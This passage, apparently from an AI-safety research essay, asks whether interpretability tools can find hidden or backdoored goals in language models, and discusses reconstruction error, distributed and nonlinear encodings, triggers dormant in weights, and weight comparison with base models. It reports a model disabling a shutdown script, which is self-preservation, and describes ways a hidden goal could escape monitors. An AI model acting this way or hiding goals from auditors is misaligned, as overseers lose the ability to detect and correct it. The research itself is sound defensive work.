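An aim like this might be little more than a stored response to a cue. To pursue an aim more flexibly, by exploiting opportunities it had never met in training, a model would have to recognise many kinds of opportunity and connect them to an outcome. Such an aim would probably be active more often, so the aims that are easiest to hide may also be the least flexible. They could still do serious harm, for example by leading a model to sabotage its user's code whenever it sees a particular company name.

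The obvious remedy is to search on unusual text, as testingthewaters recommends, though nobody knows which text would contain the trigger.

### A goal spread over many features

A goal could also be fully present in the SAE's reconstruction but spread over many features. Suppose the goal affects later layers through one direction, and 100 active features each have a strength of 1 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with that direction. Each feature contributes 0.1, so together they contribute 10. No single feature is closely aligned with the direction, and removing any one of them lowers the total by only 1%. Even an SAE that explained all of the variance would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is recognising what the features do together.

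The ten features that together moved a model's loyalty score, none of them confidently labelled for loyalty, may be a real example.

Auditors can't find a goal spread over many features by testing every group of features. If 300 features are active on a token, there are over a billion billion ways to choose ten of them. Auditors need a reason to try a particular group, such as that its features often fire together or push the output the same way. A probe can read the combined signal directly, however the SAE has divided it up, so it should do well if the goal is active often and researchers know what they are looking for. If they don't know, text descriptions of the activation may help, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in the auditing game.

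### A goal that no direction represents

The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured is part of the SAE's mistakes, which is different from the model encoding a goal nonlinearly. If the SAE's encoder has turned an ordinary direction into nonlinear error, a linear probe could still read that direction from the full activation.

A goal is nonlinearly encoded in the stricter sense if no weighted sum of the activation's numbers can detect it. For example, this happens if an activation has a value of +1 or −1 along each of two directions, all four combinations are equally common, and the goal is active when the two signs match.

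| First direction | Second direction | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | active |
| −1 | −1 | active |
| +1 | −1 | inactive |
| −1 | +1 | inactive |

The average activation is (0, 0) whether the goal is active or not, so the difference in means is zero. Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. An SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly with features for the two directions, and neither feature would reveal the goal.

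Researchers have found some representations that don't fit on single directions. Models represent days of the week in a circle, and Engels and colleagues cite "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. Neither is much like a goal. A model also has to decode a nonlinear code to act on it. A neuron that fires when the signs match adds its own direction to the residual stream, so a probe a layer or two later might find what an earlier probe missed.

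Researchers can use a small nonlinear network as the probe instead. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself and find information that the model never uses.

### A goal outside the activations

If a goal is present only at layers that the SAE doesn't cover, researchers can examine more layers, though this takes more compute. A goal that exists only in the weights until something triggers it is harder to deal with, because no activation at any layer will contain it until then.

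One solution is to examine the weights. In the second part of their study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as adding a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. That direction is part of the weights, so researchers can see what a neuron would add to the output without making it fire. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, meaning that they behaved differently when the input contained a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up traits through "subliminal learning" from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights.

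Comparing a model with its base model is the most promising way to find a rarely triggered aim, because it doesn't require the trigger. But it relies on the base model lacking the behaviour. If the aim arose in pretraining, there may be no version without it to compare with.

In the same work, Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism similar to a backdoor. A model could therefore fail to give the facts when tested while still storing them in its weights. Knowledge isn't a goal, but there is no obvious reason why training a model not to show a goal couldn't hide the goal in the same way.

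### How to look for a known goal in the error

Researchers could test the worry about reconstruction error with a model in which they had implanted a goal. They would need conversations on the same topics in which the goal did and did not affect the answer. The experiment would have three steps:

1. Split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error.
2. Train the same kind of probe on the full activation, the reconstruction and the error, then test all three in new situations.
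3. Remove the goal-related component of the error, see whether the behaviour stops, and compare this with removing a random component of the same size.

If the probe on the error worked and the one on the reconstruction failed, the SAE would have missed the information. If removing the component also stopped the behaviour without harming other abilities, that component would be helping to cause the behaviour. The SAE should be trained on the finished model. Otherwise, the goal might appear in the error only because researchers added it after training the SAE.

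A goal could plausibly be hidden in the error, the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Removing the error made Google DeepMind's probe worse at detecting harmful requests and made models worse at matching verbs to subjects. But a goal that influences many decisions might be easier for an SAE to learn.

### Does superposition leave room for a separate goal?

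These cases assume that the model contains something one could call the goal. Superposition might seem to rule this out, because if many concepts share the same neurons, no neuron belongs to the goal alone, and any change to the goal will affect other things too. On this view, an auditor who looks for the goal's location misunderstands how the model works.

However, sharing neurons doesn't prevent researchers from reading or changing directions separately. Take two directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. The activation is a d₁ + b d₂, where a is the strength of the goal and b the strength of something harmless. The readings along the two directions are

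r₁ = a + 0.1b

r₂ = b + 0.1a

If the goal is absent and b is 5, the first reading is 0.5, which might look like a weak goal. Anyone who knows both directions can correct for the overlap:

a = (r₁ − 0.1r₂) / 0.99

Here this gives (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.99 = 0. Removing everything along d₁ also does little damage to the harmless concept, shortening its component by only 0.5%. Overlap alone doesn't make a goal inseparable, but separation becomes harder when many overlapping directions are active at once or when nobody knows what they are.

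Superposition may also be more limited than researchers once thought. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is greater, but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. If she is right, a goal's direction may overlap with many others in the residual stream, while the neurons that act on it have fairly distinct functions.

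In a well-known example from image recognition, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a feature for cars that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that nothing uses that combination. This suggests checking any claim about a hidden goal by testing whether a later part of the model uses the supposed hiding place. If none does, whatever is there can't affect behaviour.

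A goal could involve many neurons and still be understandable, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts. But when Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and then simulated it from its description, the simulation repaired only 73% of the repairable damage, even though they tested strong activations, which are easier to describe. Describing neurons instead of features therefore still leaves something unexplained.

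The best evidence for a separable goal would be a single edit that changed decisions in many unrelated situations, each as expected from changing that goal, with little effect on the model's abilities. OpenAI's toxic persona feature came fairly close to this, though for a type of character rather than a goal. The evidence against a separable goal would be finding, with several methods, that every edit that weakened the goal did similar damage to unrelated abilities, and that a probe trained in one situation failed in the next. This pattern would also fit a goal that the model works out afresh in each situation, like the chess program's discovered attacks.

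### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of priorities in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, though they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and use the simplest method that works.

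Their experience with SAEs was part of the reason. They had hoped that SAEs would give a readable description of any activation, and spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. They later decided that this had taught them little, because they couldn't say what a lower but still non-zero error would let anyone do. They learned more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests, where SAE probes disappointed them. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, including hidden goals. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better than using SAEs.

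In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown, which looks like self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They found a good explanation without examining the model's activations, although a test like this could not rule out a different aim that the situation didn't trigger.

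Anthropic followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Turning activations into text has gone better, but not well enough to be a main line of defence.

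The other reasons are about urgency. After incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning was also becoming a less reliable guide to that. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes tools that read activations more valuable, but it also makes anything they miss more serious.

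In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other techniques. For finding a hidden goal, the share of concepts a method can detect matters more than how often it detects them. If it detects the goal 90% of the time, the chance of missing it on three independent occasions is only 0.1%. But if the goal is among the 10% of concepts that the method never detects, further occasions don't help. The missing concepts are also unlikely to be random, since SAEs tend to miss rare ones.

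### What defenders of a complete account answer

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people still work full time on the older aim, and lists Bushnaq and Olah among them. It classes the work as aimed at the worst case. That fits the problem of hidden goals, where one needs to know about the goal that ordinary tests are least likely to reveal.

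Some defenders object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that a ten-year limit would have discouraged them. Nanda and colleagues agree that curiosity sometimes leads to breakthroughs and want part of the field to do curiosity-driven research, but they think too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it. Another reply in the same discussion is that most progress comes from small improvements, so reducing the risk doesn't require a full theory of intelligence.

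*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers must score higher on a benchmark than methods that need fewer resources, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

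This criticism is partly valid for hidden goals, because researchers can measure how often a tool finds goals they have planted, but not how often it misses goals that nobody knows about. Nanda and colleagues accept that a good benchmark score can mislead. They propose to keep looking for differences between the benchmark and the real problem, and to change the benchmark when they find one.

Even with a complete decomposition, an auditor would need judgement to recognise a goal among an enormous number of parts. A list of the parts active on each token would also omit any goal whose trigger had not yet appeared. Finding such a goal would require an account of what the weights could do on text that nobody has tried.
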